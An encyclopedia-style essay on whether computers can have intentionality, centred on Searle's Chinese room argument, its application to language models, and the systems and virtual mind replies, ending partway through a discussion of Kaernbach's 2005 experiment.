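# Can Computers Have Intentionality? The Chinese Room and the Attribution of Mental States to Software

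## Intentionality, programs and the question at issue

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it will rain tomorrow is about tomorrow's weather, and a child's fear of the neighbour's dog is about the dog, but a raindrop is not about anything. Philosophers disagree over whether a computer could have such states, or whether all the meaning in its output comes from the people who program it and read it. The best-known argument against computer intentionality is the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980 to argue that running a program is never enough to produce intentionality. After decades of replies, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* finds no consensus on whether the argument is sound. The question also matters to ethics because some accounts of moral agency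 require intentionality, though the philosopher James Moor argued in 2006 that machine ethics need not wait for an answer.

### Aboutness and its neighbours

The word "intentionality" comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. Medieval philosophers coined the term, and Franz Brentano revived it in his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* of 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* finds three claims in Brentano's two short paragraphs on it. The first is that mental states such as loving, judging and desiring point at things other than themselves. The second is that these things have "intentional inexistence". Scholars still argue about this phrase, by which Brentano may have meant that the object exists inside the mind, that it need not exist at all, or both. The third is that all mental states have intentionality and nothing physical does.

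The claim that no physical thing has intentionality would settle the debate over computers, but it would also rule out intentionality in brains, which are physical too. Anyone who thinks that people are entirely physical has to accept that some physical things have intentionality, and explain which ones do and why. Most of the arguments about computers are about that question.

Intentionality is easily confused with intending to do something. An intention to buy bread is an intentional state, meaning a mental state with content, but so are the belief that the bakery is open and the fear that it has sold out, and neither of those is a plan. Asking whether a computer has intentionality is therefore different from asking whether it acts on purpose.

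Consciousness is harder to separate from intentionality. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gives undirected anxiety as a mental state that lacks intentionality, since a person can feel anxious without being anxious about anything. A state can also be about something without being conscious at the time. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, explains Searle's view with the example of a person in deep sleep who still believes that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Philosophers still dispute whether the two are fully independent. Searle later held that a state must at least be available to consciousness to count as mental. Most philosophers of mind treat consciousness and intentionality as separate problems.

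Intentionality is also different from intelligence, in the sense of doing difficult things well. Searle's desk adding machine calculates reliably but, he says, has no intentionality. A silly belief is about its object just as much as a clever one is. Skill might be good evidence of intentionality, but that needs an argument.

### Content, truth and error

The content of a state is what it represents. When someone believes that the shop is open, the content of the belief is that the shop is open, and the belief is true if the shop is open and false if it is not. Someone who hopes or fears that the shop is open has a different attitude to the same content.

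Hopes and desires are not true or false, so truth alone cannot explain content. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made the point in 1957 with a shopping list. A customer carries a list around a store and puts things in a bag, while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. The two lists may match word for word. But if the detective's list differs from what is in the bag, the detective should correct the list, whereas if the customer's list differs, the mistake is in the shopping. A belief is like the detective's list because it ought to fit the world, while a desire is like the customer's because the world has to change to fit it. Searle uses the phrase "conditions of satisfaction" for how things would have to be for a belief to be true, a desire fulfilled or an intention carried out.

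Content in this sense does not require its object to exist. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a person can want a two-ton diamond even if there never has been one and never will be. People have believed in Poseidon and children believe in Santa Claus, and these are different beliefs even though neither figure exists. The object of such a belief can't be an idea in the believer's head, because everyone can agree that the idea of Poseidon exists without believing in Poseidon. Similarly, whoever wants the diamond already has the idea of it, so the idea can't be what they want. Ordinary relations do require their objects to exist. Cleopatra can't kiss Caesar unless there is a Caesar, but a reader can love Anna Karenina even though she is fictional.

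How the thinker picks out the object also matters. Suppose Jones is the Mad Strangler. A man who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, whatever he thinks. But if he believes Jones is harmless, it does not follow that he believes the Mad Strangler is harmless.

A state with content can also be wrong, which is a demanding requirement. Smoke indicates fire in a sense that the philosopher Paul Grice distinguished in 1957, but smoke cannot indicate fire falsely, because without a fire there is no smoke. A person can, however, shout the word "fire" in a building where nothing is burning. A reliable link between two things is therefore not enough for content. Anyone who claims that a state inside a computer represents something has to explain what would make that state incorrect and what fixes the standard.

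### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

One possible answer is that people fix the standard. Searle sorts the cases with three sentences about thirst, which Jafarov sets side by side.

A woman who has drunk nothing all day is thirsty, and her thirst includes a desire for water. That desire is about water whether or not anyone else interprets her that way. It has original intentionality, which Searle also calls intrinsic, meaning that it is about something independently of any interpreter, user or maker.

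Now suppose she writes in French that she is thirsty. The ink marks are literally about thirst too, but only because French speakers use such marks that way. Had French developed differently, the same shapes could have meant something else, or nothing. The marks therefore have derived intentionality. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* describes Searle as grounding linguistic meaning in the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain.

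Her lawn has had no water for a week, and she calls it thirsty as well. The lawn has no mental state that is about anything. It absorbs water and does badly without it, and "thirsty" describes this figuratively. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, although strictly it is a figure of speech and not a kind of intentionality. People similarly say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. Searle suggests that such talk comes naturally because tools are extensions of human purposes.

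Dennett and Haugeland describe an encyclopedia whose owners move all its text into a computer and add a system for answering typed questions. A naive user might feel that somebody was replying. On the common view, the answers, like the printed pages, are about Paris or icebergs only because of the practices of the people who wrote and consult them. Searle thinks this is true of every programmed computer. Dennett rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality and maintains that no intentionality is original, including that of humans.

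### Programs and what carries them out

A program is a set of exact rules for changing symbols. For example, a person could follow a two-rule program by writing a row of triangles and squares, looking up each mark in turn from the right-hand end, and stopping when there are no marks left.

| Mark you find | Mark to write in its place | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| △ | □ | Stop |
| □ | △ | Move one place left and look up that mark |

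Starting with □ △ □ □, the procedure changes the last square to a triangle and does the same to the square to its left. It then changes the next mark, a triangle, to a square and stops, leaving □ □ △ △.

Anyone can do this correctly without knowing what the marks stand for. If a triangle means 0 and a square means 1, the row went from 1011 to 1100 in binary, or from eleven to twelve, so the table adds one. If a triangle means 1 and a square means 0, the same row went from 0100 to 0011, or from four to three, so the table subtracts one. Both readings work for every row that contains at least one triangle, and nothing in the shapes or the rules favours either.

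Syntax consists of the symbols' shapes and the rules that operate on shape alone. Semantics is what the symbols mean or refer to. When Searle calls a program "formal", he means that the person or machine following it can identify the symbols entirely by their shapes.

To implement a program is to carry it out physically. In the example, a reader with a pencil implements the table. In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing described a larger example, a "paper machine" for chess, which was a list of simple instructions in English for a person to follow. The person would not have to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols recorded chess moves. Programs can be implemented in very odd ways. Searle cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who showed in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. But a program that is not implemented does nothing.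 Dennett makes this point against Searle's talk of a program "by itself", arguing that a program lying on a shelf cannot cause even a simple addition.

The reader with the pencil sees a triangle and understands the English instruction about triangles, but nothing inside an electronic computer literally reads a symbol. Voltages cause other voltages, and people describe them as 1s and 0s because they find the description useful.

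### Functionalism

The fact that such different things can carry out the same program suggested a theory of mind called functionalism. It holds that a mental state is the state it is because of its causal role, not the material it is made of. The usual comparison is with a doorstop, which can be wood, rubber or a heavy book, as long as it holds a door open. A functionalist might likewise say that the belief that it is raining is whatever state tends to be caused by rain on the window and leads a person who wants to stay dry to pick up an umbrella. Functionalism is attractive because it allows other kinds of creature to have mental states. An extraterrestrial with no neurons could be in pain, as long as something in it played the causal role that pain plays in people.

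Computationalism is a more specific version of functionalism, in which the roles that matter are roles in processing information. If computationalism is right, it is hard to see why a computer with the right program could not have beliefs. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the claim that a suitably programmed computer thereby has a mind and literally understands. But a functionalist can agree with Searle that outward conversation alone is not enough for a mind, because functionalism also requires the right causes to be at work inside the system.

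### Language models

Searle had in mind programs that people wrote rule by rule. His main example came from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose software answered questions about short restaurant stories by using a hand-built store of facts about restaurants. Today's chatbots run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetical units with adjustable numbers on the links between them. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of text and usually train it further to follow instructions. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's predictions with what actually comes next in a vast body of text and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes a rule about hamburgers or tipping. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, Schank's program could rarely surprise its programmers, while a language model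 can produce paragraph after paragraph that surprises its builders. But once training ends, the model still runs as a definite procedure of arithmetic on numbers, and a person with enough paper, dice for the random choices and an enormous amount of time could work through it by hand. Language models are therefore not exempt from Searle's argument simply because no one wrote their rules, and he did say that it applied to any computer simulation of human mental phenomena.

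### Three questions

"Can a computer think?" combines questions that have different answers. Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, complained that people had replaced one of these questions with another without saying so.

Searle thinks a machine could obviously have intentionality, since human beings are biological machines. In his *Scientific American* article, he also allows that someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, but says that nobody yet knows whether that is possible.

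The question is whether running a program is enough to make something think. Searle answers no, and the words "solely in virtue of" are essential to how he states the question. He grants that a thing that runs a program can think, because on a loose enough description a human brain runs any number of programs, but he denies that running the program is what makes it think. Computational functionalists answer yes, provided that it is the right program and that something really is running it.

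An answer about programs in general does not settle whether present software has intentionality. A functionalist can hold that the right program would have beliefs but that no program now running is the right one. Someone who agrees with Searle that no program suffices for intentionality may still have to ask whether a particular machine has acquired it in some other way, for instance through cameras and a history of learning that connect its internal states to the things they stand for.

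## Searle's Chinese room argument

Searle's paper appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in September 1980, along with 27 commentaries by other researchers and his replies. By then some people in artificial intelligence were claiming that their programs understood English sentences. Searle took Schank's story program at Yale as his example and designed the Chinese room argument to match the way it worked.

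### Schank's story program

Schank's group called the program SAM, for Script Applier Mechanism. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* gives a story that SAM processed. In the story, John goes to a restaurant, where the hostess seats him and gives him a menu. He orders lobster from the waiter, the food arrives quickly, and he leaves a large tip and goes. The story doesn't state that John ate anything or paid for it. But when someone typed in a question about what John ate, SAM printed "Lobster", and when someone typed in a question about who paid the bill, it printed "John".

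SAM could do this because its programmers had given it a script, a stored description of a familiar situation and the events that normally occur in it. The restaurant script included reading a menu, ordering, eating, getting a check and paying. SAM matched the events in the story to events in the script and filled in the steps between them.

The script also ranked the customer's goals, with eating at the top and steps such as ordering and paying below it. When asked why the hostess gave John a menu, SAM moved from getting a menu to the next goal and printed that John could then order. SAM could also correct a questioner. When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, it printed that the hostess did. The script treated getting a menu as fixed and the person who brings it as variable, so the program processed the question as one about the person.

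Lehnert acknowledges that the script would not help if John's chair collapsed and he sued the restaurant, because the group had no general way to recognise which odd events mattered or to work out what would follow from them. Searle imagines a program without such gaps, so his argument does not depend on them.

Searle gives two example stories about a man who orders a hamburger. In one, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. In the other, he is very pleased with it and tips the waitress generously. Asked whether the man ate his hamburger, readers will answer no for the first story and yes for the second, although neither story mentions eating. According to Searle, Schank's machines could answer such questions in much the same way.

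Searle says supporters of strong AI claim that the machine literally understands the story and that the machine and its program explain how people understand stories. He adds in a note that Schank need not accept either claim. Schank's wording was inconsistent; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, he credits the computer with understanding in the title of one 1978 paper but credits the program in the text. Searle does not object to what he calls weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for stating and testing hypotheses about the mind.

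### Inside the room

Searle proposes to test a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds do. He imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, and isn't even confident that he could tell written Chinese from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles.

Next he receives a second batch of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching it to the first batch. He understands the rules, but they identify the Chinese symbols only by shape. Finally he receives a third batch, with more English rules for matching the new symbols to the earlier ones and for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back. The people outside have names for all of these things, but he does not know the names.

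| In the room | Name used outside | Counterpart in SAM |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of Chinese | "A script" | Stored facts about restaurants |
| Second batch | "A story" | John and the lobster |
| Third batch | "Questions" | What did John eat? |
| Symbols he hands back | "Answers to the questions" | Lobster |
| Rules in English | "The program" | SAM's instructions |

Searle then supposes that he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from those of a native Chinese speaker. He would therefore pass a Chinese version of the Turing test. Turing proposed in 1950 that a computer should count as intelligent if it could pass for a person in a typed conversation.

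The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, his native language. To someone reading his answers, the Chinese ones and the English ones are equally good. But he answers the English questions by understanding the stories and the Chinese questions by matching shapes. The same man produces both sets of answers, so a difference in intelligence or patience can't explain why he understands one set and not the other.

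Searle then returns to the claim that the machine understands. He has the program and gives the right answers, yet he does not understand a word of the Chinese stories. Schank's computer has nothing that he lacks in the Chinese case, so he concludes that it does not understand its stories either, in Chinese or in English.

Searle's case against the claim about explanation is weaker. If a program can run without any understanding, it cannot by itself explain understanding, but it might still be part of the explanation. A supporter of strong AI could say that when Searle reads English he is manipulating symbols too, only more of them. Searle finds this incredible and says nobody has given a reason to believe it, but he admits that he has not shown it to be false. A psychologist who uses programs to model how people follow stories could therefore accept everything the Chinese room shows and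 keep using them.

### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates a narrow argument about understanding Chinese from the broader conclusions that Searle drew about minds. In slightly different words, the narrow argument is:

1. If strong AI is true, then some program for conversing in Chinese gives an understanding of Chinese to every system that runs it.
2. A man could run any such program without coming to understand Chinese by doing so.
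3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 states strong AI's claim, and the thought experiment supports premise 2. "System" includes people as well as electronic computers. Since premise 1 applies to every system that runs the program, a single exception refutes strong AI.

The words "by doing so" are important. If the man took Chinese lessons in the evenings, he would come to understand the symbols because of the lessons, not the program. A native Chinese speaker who took over his job would also understand them, but again not because of the program.

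Premise 2 also describes only a possibility. Nobody has ever held a fluent conversation by following a Chinese program by hand, and an imaginary man can't be a counterexample to a claim about systems that actually exist. The argument therefore works only if strong AI implies that any possible system running the program would understand. Searle reads it this way, since he takes strong AI to claim that having intentionality consists in running the right program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Damper's 2006 five-step version of the argument, which uses modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity), and Shaffer's 2009 response to it.

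In the systems reply, critics of the argument say that the man is only part of the system that runs the program, so his failure to understand Chinese does not show that the whole system fails to understand it. Others doubt that intuitions about such a strange case are reliable. Sprevak (2007) objects to the assumption that any system, including a man in a room, can run any program.

There is also a gap between Searle's premises about understanding Chinese and his conclusion about intentionality in general. In a note, Searle says that understanding requires both having intentional states and getting things right, and that only having the states matters for his purposes. The man in the room has no beliefs, true or false, about the hamburger in the Chinese story. But this is only one kind of case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, someone might think that a sophisticated robot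 could have the beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding any human language. Searle would have to extend the thought experiment to such states, for example by arguing that the man could, without becoming thirsty, follow a program meant to produce a desire for water. In 1984 he set out a more general argument, from syntax and semantics, that does not need a new thought experiment for each mental state.

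### The five propositions

Searle's abstract sets out the wider argument in five propositions. He starts from the first two and derives the other three:

1. Certain processes in the brain are enough to produce intentionality.
2. Running a program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality.
3. The brain therefore does not produce intentionality just by running a program. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Anything that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain. (From 1.)
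5. Nobody could therefore create intentionality artificially just by designing a program. They would have to duplicate the causal powers of the brain. (From 2 and 4.)

The Chinese room thought experiment supports only proposition 2. Searle assumes proposition 1 as an empirical fact. Together the two propositions imply proposition 3, because if the brain produces intentionality and no program is sufficient for it, the brain must do more than run a program.

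Searle calls proposition 4 a trivial consequence of proposition 1, but that depends on what "causal powers equal to those of the brain" means. A gas flame can boil water, and anything else that boils water must have an equal power to heat it, but an electric kettle does this without burning gas. Likewise, if the phrase only means the power to produce intentionality, proposition 4 is trivial and does not limit what a thinking machine can be made of. If it means the particular chemistry of neurons, proposition 4 does not follow, because proposition 1 gives one way to produce intentionality without ruling out others.

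Searle seems to intend the weaker meaning, because he allows that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains are made of different stuff. But he also writes that intentionality is as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on the biochemistry of its origins. The five propositions do not establish this biological conjecture. On the weaker meaning, proposition 5 adds little to proposition 2. It implies that a thinking machine needs something more than a program, but does not specify what else it needs.

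Searle also argues that strong AI depends on a kind of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. A program is the same program whatever runs it, so if a mind were a program, what makes it a mind would have no essential connection with the brain. He grants that this is not Descartes's dualism, which has two kinds of substance. A functionalist could reply that doorstops can be made of many materials without being immaterial. The disagreement is then over whether understanding is more like holding a door open, which many materials can do, or more like producing milk, which takes a particular chemistry.

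### What Searle grants

Searle thinks that human beings are thinking machines, though his paper is easy to read as an attack on the idea that a machine could think. If someone built an artificial nervous system enough like a human one, with neurons, axons and dendrites, he thinks it obviously could think too, because duplicating the causes would duplicate the effects. He compares the open question of whether other materials would work to asking whether photosynthesis could happen with something chemically different from chlorophyll.

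Searle also grants that understanding comes in degrees. He understands stories in English, understands them less well in French and even less well in German, and doesn't understand them at all in Chinese. His critics had pointed out that there are different kinds and levels of understanding, and that whether something understands is sometimes a matter for decision. He answers "of course, of course", and says that his argument needs only clear cases of understanding and clear cases of its absence. His car and his adding machine clearly understand nothing, as "they are not in that line of business".

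Searle thinks that Schank's computer has no understanding of stories at all, not even the partial understanding he has of German. He would not object if someone said that the computer understood only in the loose sense in which an automatic door "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell. But the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written in 1963 that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as human cognition, and Searle set out to refute that claim.

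### Why the argument covers any program

Searle used Schank's program because he knew it best. He thinks the same argument applies to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which discusses and moves toy blocks, to Weizenbaum's conversation program ELIZA, and to "any Turing machine simulation of human mental phenomena". A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to a fixed table. It can carry out any computation that an ordinary digital computer can, given enough time and memory.

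Searle argues that this applies to any computer program, because a human being could follow the same formal rules without understanding anything. A better program would give the man in the room a longer rule book, but he would still identify the symbols only by their shape, so improvements in what programs can do do not affect the argument.

The rule book for a trained neural network would consist mostly of arithmetic. The man would look up a list of numbers for each Chinese symbol in the question. He would combine these with the enormous set of numbers fixed by training, using multiplication and addition, and use the results to choose a symbol for his answer. Then he would add that symbol to the sequence and repeat the process to choose the next one. He would never learn from the procedure that one of the symbols meant "hamburger". He could even do the training by hand, since it also consists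 of following rules.

Neural networks do not have to be computer programs, however. Engineers could also build one from physical units that all work at once, and it is less obvious that one man working through a rule book would be doing the same thing. Searle later adapted his argument to connectionism, the approach to AI and the mind based on neural networks. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, examines two of these adaptations and argues that both are fallacious. In the gym, people take the place of the network's units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Copeland's objection that even if none of the players understands Chinese, it does not follow that the simulation as a whole does not understand it. Present-day language models run on digital computers, so Searle's 1980 argument applies to them without adaptation.

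### Forerunners

Earlier thinkers had used similar thought experiments, including Gottfried Leibniz in section 17 of his *Monadology*. He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Like Searle, Leibniz contrasts what a machine seems to do with what goes on inside it. But his mill has no program, and his visitor only looks around, whereas Searle's man carries out the program himself. Leibniz also concluded that no machine could account for perception. Searle rejects this conclusion, which would rule out the brain as well.

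Turing's paper machine for chess is closer to Searle's room, since it has a rule book and an operator who follows it without understanding. Its background was Turing's work during the Second World War, when he wrote programs in English for human clerks who did not need to know what their calculations were for. Turing did not use the paper machine to argue that machines cannot understand, and he expected electronic computers to show apparently intelligent behaviour before long.

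In his 1961 story "The Game", the Soviet physicist Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, has a professor use a game to argue that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. An English translation appears in hardproblem.ru's *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle’s 1980 discussion* (2018). The professor persuades 1,400 young mathematicians to sit in a Moscow stadium for about four hours, doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day he tells them that they acted as the parts of a computer and translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though none of them knows Portuguese. One word came out as nonsense because a bored student had left early.

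One of the mathematicians protests that single neurons don't think either, and that many of them produce a thought together. The professor mocks the idea that "machine superthoughts" filled the air above the stadium, but he does not really answer the objection. The objection is harder to make against Searle's version, because one man carries out the whole program and, in Searle's reply to the systems objection, even memorises it. The stadium story also has no equivalent of the English stories, which let Searle compare understanding with not understanding in the same person.

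In Ned Block's 1978 thought experiment, every citizen of China has a telephone and a list of people to call whenever it rings. The pattern of calls matches the pattern of neurons firing in someone in pain. If functionalism is true, it seems that the nation as a whole should be in pain, even if no citizen is. Lawrence Davis had described a similar case in a 1974 talk, in which offices full of people run a giant robot. Block and Searle both object to functionalism by replacing the parts of a mind with people, but Block was mainly concerned with how pain feels, not with what mental states are about. His example also has no counterpart to the man in Searle's room, who can report that he does not understand Chinese. A citizen can report only on his own pain, so Block has to ask his readers whether they find it plausible that the nation is in pain.

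## Whether something other than the man understands

The man in Searle's room can report that he does not understand Chinese, but he cannot report whether anything else does. Many critics believe him and still reject the argument. They say that if running a program does produce understanding, there is no reason to expect it in the person who follows the program's instructions.

### The systems reply

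Supporters of the systems reply say that the whole system understands Chinese. The system includes the man, the rule book, the stock of Chinese symbols and the scratch paper he works on. The man does the job of a computer's central processor, which carries out instructions one after another. Nobody claims that a processor understands stories, and supporters say the man's ignorance of Chinese matters no more than the processor's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ned Block was one of the first to argue for this reply, and many others have agreed, including Douglas Hofstadter, Jerry Fodor and Ray Kurzweil.

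Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that people, not brains, understand English, though they need their brains to do so. On her view, Searle looks for understanding in the wrong kind of thing, the part that does the processing. She also thinks his story encourages this mistake because the man, unlike a processor, is conscious, so readers naturally imagine the scene from his point of view.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, yet he still would not know which symbol means "hamburger". Searle concludes that the system does not understand Chinese either, because it is only a part of him. He says he feels somewhat embarrassed to give even this answer, because he finds it so implausible that a man and some bits of paper could together understand what the man alone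 does not.

There is a case for allowing Searle to move the rule book into the man's memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a man with memory loss, whom they call Otto, can use a notebook to do what other people do with their memories. If it doesn't matter whether Otto's information is in his head or his notebook, it shouldn't matter whether the man in the room memorises the rules or reads them from a book. Once he has memorised them, he should have whatever abilities the room had. However, Otto can use his notebook for his own purposes, such as finding an address he wants to visit. The man can't use anything in the Chinese stories for purposes of his own, so an ability might be somewhere in his head without being available to him.

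### From the man to his parts

Copeland agrees with Searle that Schank's program, SAM, did not understand, but he objects to Searle's reasoning. The man's failure to understand Chinese does not by itself imply that the system fails to understand it. Similarly, a cleaner may never have sold pyjamas to Korea even though the company he works for has. Copeland does not claim that any such system understands.

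In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, Damper (2004) objects to a similar example of Copeland's, about a company's taxable assets, on the grounds that a company is a legal creation that acts for people and the room is not. This does not rescue the inference from the man to the room, because any case in which a whole does what one of its members doesn't do is enough to show that this form of argument is unreliable. Damper also complains, more fairly, that if supporters of the systems reply claim only that the system could understand Chinese, then Copeland has made the same reply in more careful words.

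Having the man memorise the program repairs Searle's original argument, but only with an extra assumption. The system is now part of the man, so Searle must assume that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can either. Copeland calls this the Part-Of principle. It is false as a general rule, because a white blood cell can squeeze through the wall of a blood vessel and a person can't. Searle could restrict the principle to mental abilities, so Copeland offers a case closer to the one in dispute.

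He imagines that AI researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, without harming any of his faculties. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about the past and future. The researchers type in formulas and the proofs appear on a screen, which the man watches without comprehension. So a part of the man can prove theorems that he can't. If Searle replied that the man can prove them because a part of him does, Searle would have to disregard the man's denial that he can. Searle could then hardly treat it as conclusive when the man in the Chinese room denies that he understands Chinese.

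Damper finds the kidnapping wildly implausible, but nobody could memorise a program that passes for a native speaker either. A better answer for Searle would be that the patch of cortex proves theorems only as an adding machine adds, without understanding them, so the case doesn't show that part of a man can understand what the man himself does not. Copeland tries to block this answer by imagining a liver that does the work of a brain while still in the body, which would extend the counterexample to every form of cognition. He also notes that Searle is willing to say that his own brain understands English, so Searle can't object that only whole people understand things.

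Searle's own views count against the principle too. He thinks anything with the causal powers of a brain would have a mind. Suppose a surgeon could give the man a second living brain, one that had learned Chinese in childhood, and connect it only to a keyboard and a screen. A part of the man would then understand Chinese although he did not. Searle would have to explain why a memorised program differs from the second brain. He would presumably say that a program only manipulates symbols and that this is never enough for understanding, but he set out to show that with the thought experiment.

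### Shapes and stomachs

Some critics replied that the man who has memorised the program contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the two have little to do with each other. Searle answers that they are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He adds that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one, because the rules the man follows are in English.

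This is a fair description of what the man knows while he applies the rules, but less clearly one of a Chinese-speaking subsystem, if there is one. A supporter of the reply could say that only the man attends to the shapes, and that the subsystem is no more aware of them than an English reader is of her neurons firing.

Searle also sees no reason to believe that the Chinese subsystem exists. The only grounds he can find are that the man has a program and gives the right answers, and he and his opponents disagree precisely about whether that is enough. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that the system understands, but Copeland makes no such claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaffer agreed in 2009 that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, but argued that a version about possibility succeeds, because there are possible worlds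 in which understanding emerges from complex manipulation of symbols. Searle would deny that such worlds exist.

Searle argues that if a program with suitable inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, we would have to attribute minds to things that obviously lack them. At some level of description, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs, but it understands nothing. He rejects the reply that the stomach is different because it takes in food while the Chinese subsystem takes in information. The Chinese symbols are no more informative to the man than food is, and outside interpreters could treat his digestion as information processing too.

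Supporters of strong AI can resist the comparison with a stomach. They claim that the right program is enough for understanding, and Searle gives no reason to think that a stomach runs a program for conversing in Chinese. Anyone who read answers about hamburgers into its contents would be making them up. Searle has a stronger argument when he says that a theory of mind must distinguish minds from other things by features of the things themselves. He cites John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. If McCarthy is right, Searle says, minds are everywhere, and strong AI cannot explain how they differ from thermostats and livers.

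### The virtual mind reply

Other critics agree that the man does not understand Chinese and don't claim that the whole system does. They say the running program may create a new entity that understands it. Marvin Minsky suggested this virtual mind reply in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. A virtual mind would exist because a program was running, as a character in a video game does, and "virtual" here does not mean imaginary. A game might include a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, but the console that runs the game is not both clever and stupid.

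The philosopher David Cole developed the reply in 1991 and 1994. He noticed that Searle says very little about the conversation itself. Schank's program answered a few questions about what other people did in a restaurant. A program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would also have to handle questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", and its answers would not describe Searle. They would not depend on his memories, his beliefs or, apart from his willingness to work, his personality. So if anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, and his failure to understand them does not show that nobody does.

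Cole then supposes that one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers might suggest, for example, a retired teacher who remembers her childhood in Shanghai and says that she knows no Korean. The Korean answers might suggest a young fisherman who has never heard of her and says that he knows no Chinese. The argument runs as follows:

1. If there are minds behind the answers, one knows Chinese and no Korean, and the other knows Korean and no Chinese.
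2. Nothing can both know Korean and not know it, so these are two minds.
3. One man, working as part of one system, produces all the answers.
4. Two different minds can't both be identical with the man, or both be identical with the system.

This does not strictly rule out that one of the minds is the system and the other is not, but the case gives no reason to choose one over the other. Cole concludes that minds, and people in general, are more abstract than the physical systems that realise them.

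The argument identifies what would understand Chinese if anything did, but it does not show that anything does. A novelist can write dialogue for two characters who don't speak each other's language, and nobody concludes that the book contains two minds. However, the novelist understands both characters' lines, while the man in the room understands neither the Chinese nor the Korean, so something else must explain why the answers make sense. Searle would point to the people who wrote the program. Damper reports that his students are especially persuaded by the idea that any intelligence lies in the rule book, because a knowledgeable engineer compiled it. That idea is closer to Searle's view than to Cole's, since it makes the book's intelligence depend on the engineer's.

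The virtual mind reply also suggests that memorising the program might put a second mind in Searle's head. Cole and Block both argue that he would not become the system, and that the result would be more like multiple personality. Daniel Dennett suggested in 1980 that the Chinese speaker might even have engulfed the English one. John Haugeland says that Searle imagines consciously carrying out the operations that implement another mind, so Searle's own experience is irrelevant. Chalmers, writing in 1996, calls the man a "demon" who only helps the causal process along. He thinks that both minds could occupy the same space, because the pattern of organisation that would give rise to the Chinese speaker's experiences is different from the pattern in the man's own brain. Tim Maudlin similarly argued in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to rule out two separate minds existing at the same time.

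### Doubts about virtual minds

Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's paper, recalls in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* that he first thought the systems reply was right but later sided with Searle on the essential point. He now considers the case where the man memorises the program decisive against that reply. Once the man has absorbed the whole system, Harnad thinks, people who insist there is a second understander inside him are inventing one to save their theory.

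Harnad debated virtual minds in 1992 with the computer scientists Donald Perlis and Patrick Hayes. People can read the same activity in a computer as binary code, as a Lisp program, or as a conversation in English. Perlis argued that computationalists should accept a mind at the level of the conversation as real, and that Searle would have such a second mind if he memorised the program. Harnad regarded the supposed mind as an interpretation people impose on the symbols. But he also wrote that speculation about extra minds shows the Chinese room argument is not a proof, and Damper remarks that Searle's opponents would heartily agree.

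The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagines the room expanded to the size of India, with India's people doing the processing. He finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could accompany their work without affecting their own consciousness. Supporters of the virtual mind reply would expect the workers to notice nothing, so the example mainly shows how strange their view is. Penrose also rejects the reply because he believes Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems show that computation can't account for consciousness. Chalmers and others dispute that the theorems show this.

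Christian Kaernbach tried to test the virtual mind reply by experiment in 2005. He used a finite field, a small number system in which adding or multiplying any two members gives another member, and replaced the numbers with letters. Participants who did not know that the letters stood for numbers learned the rules, first from a table and eventually by heart, much as Searle's man first uses a rule book and then memorises it. They mastered the rules but did not report any knowledge of what the letters meant.

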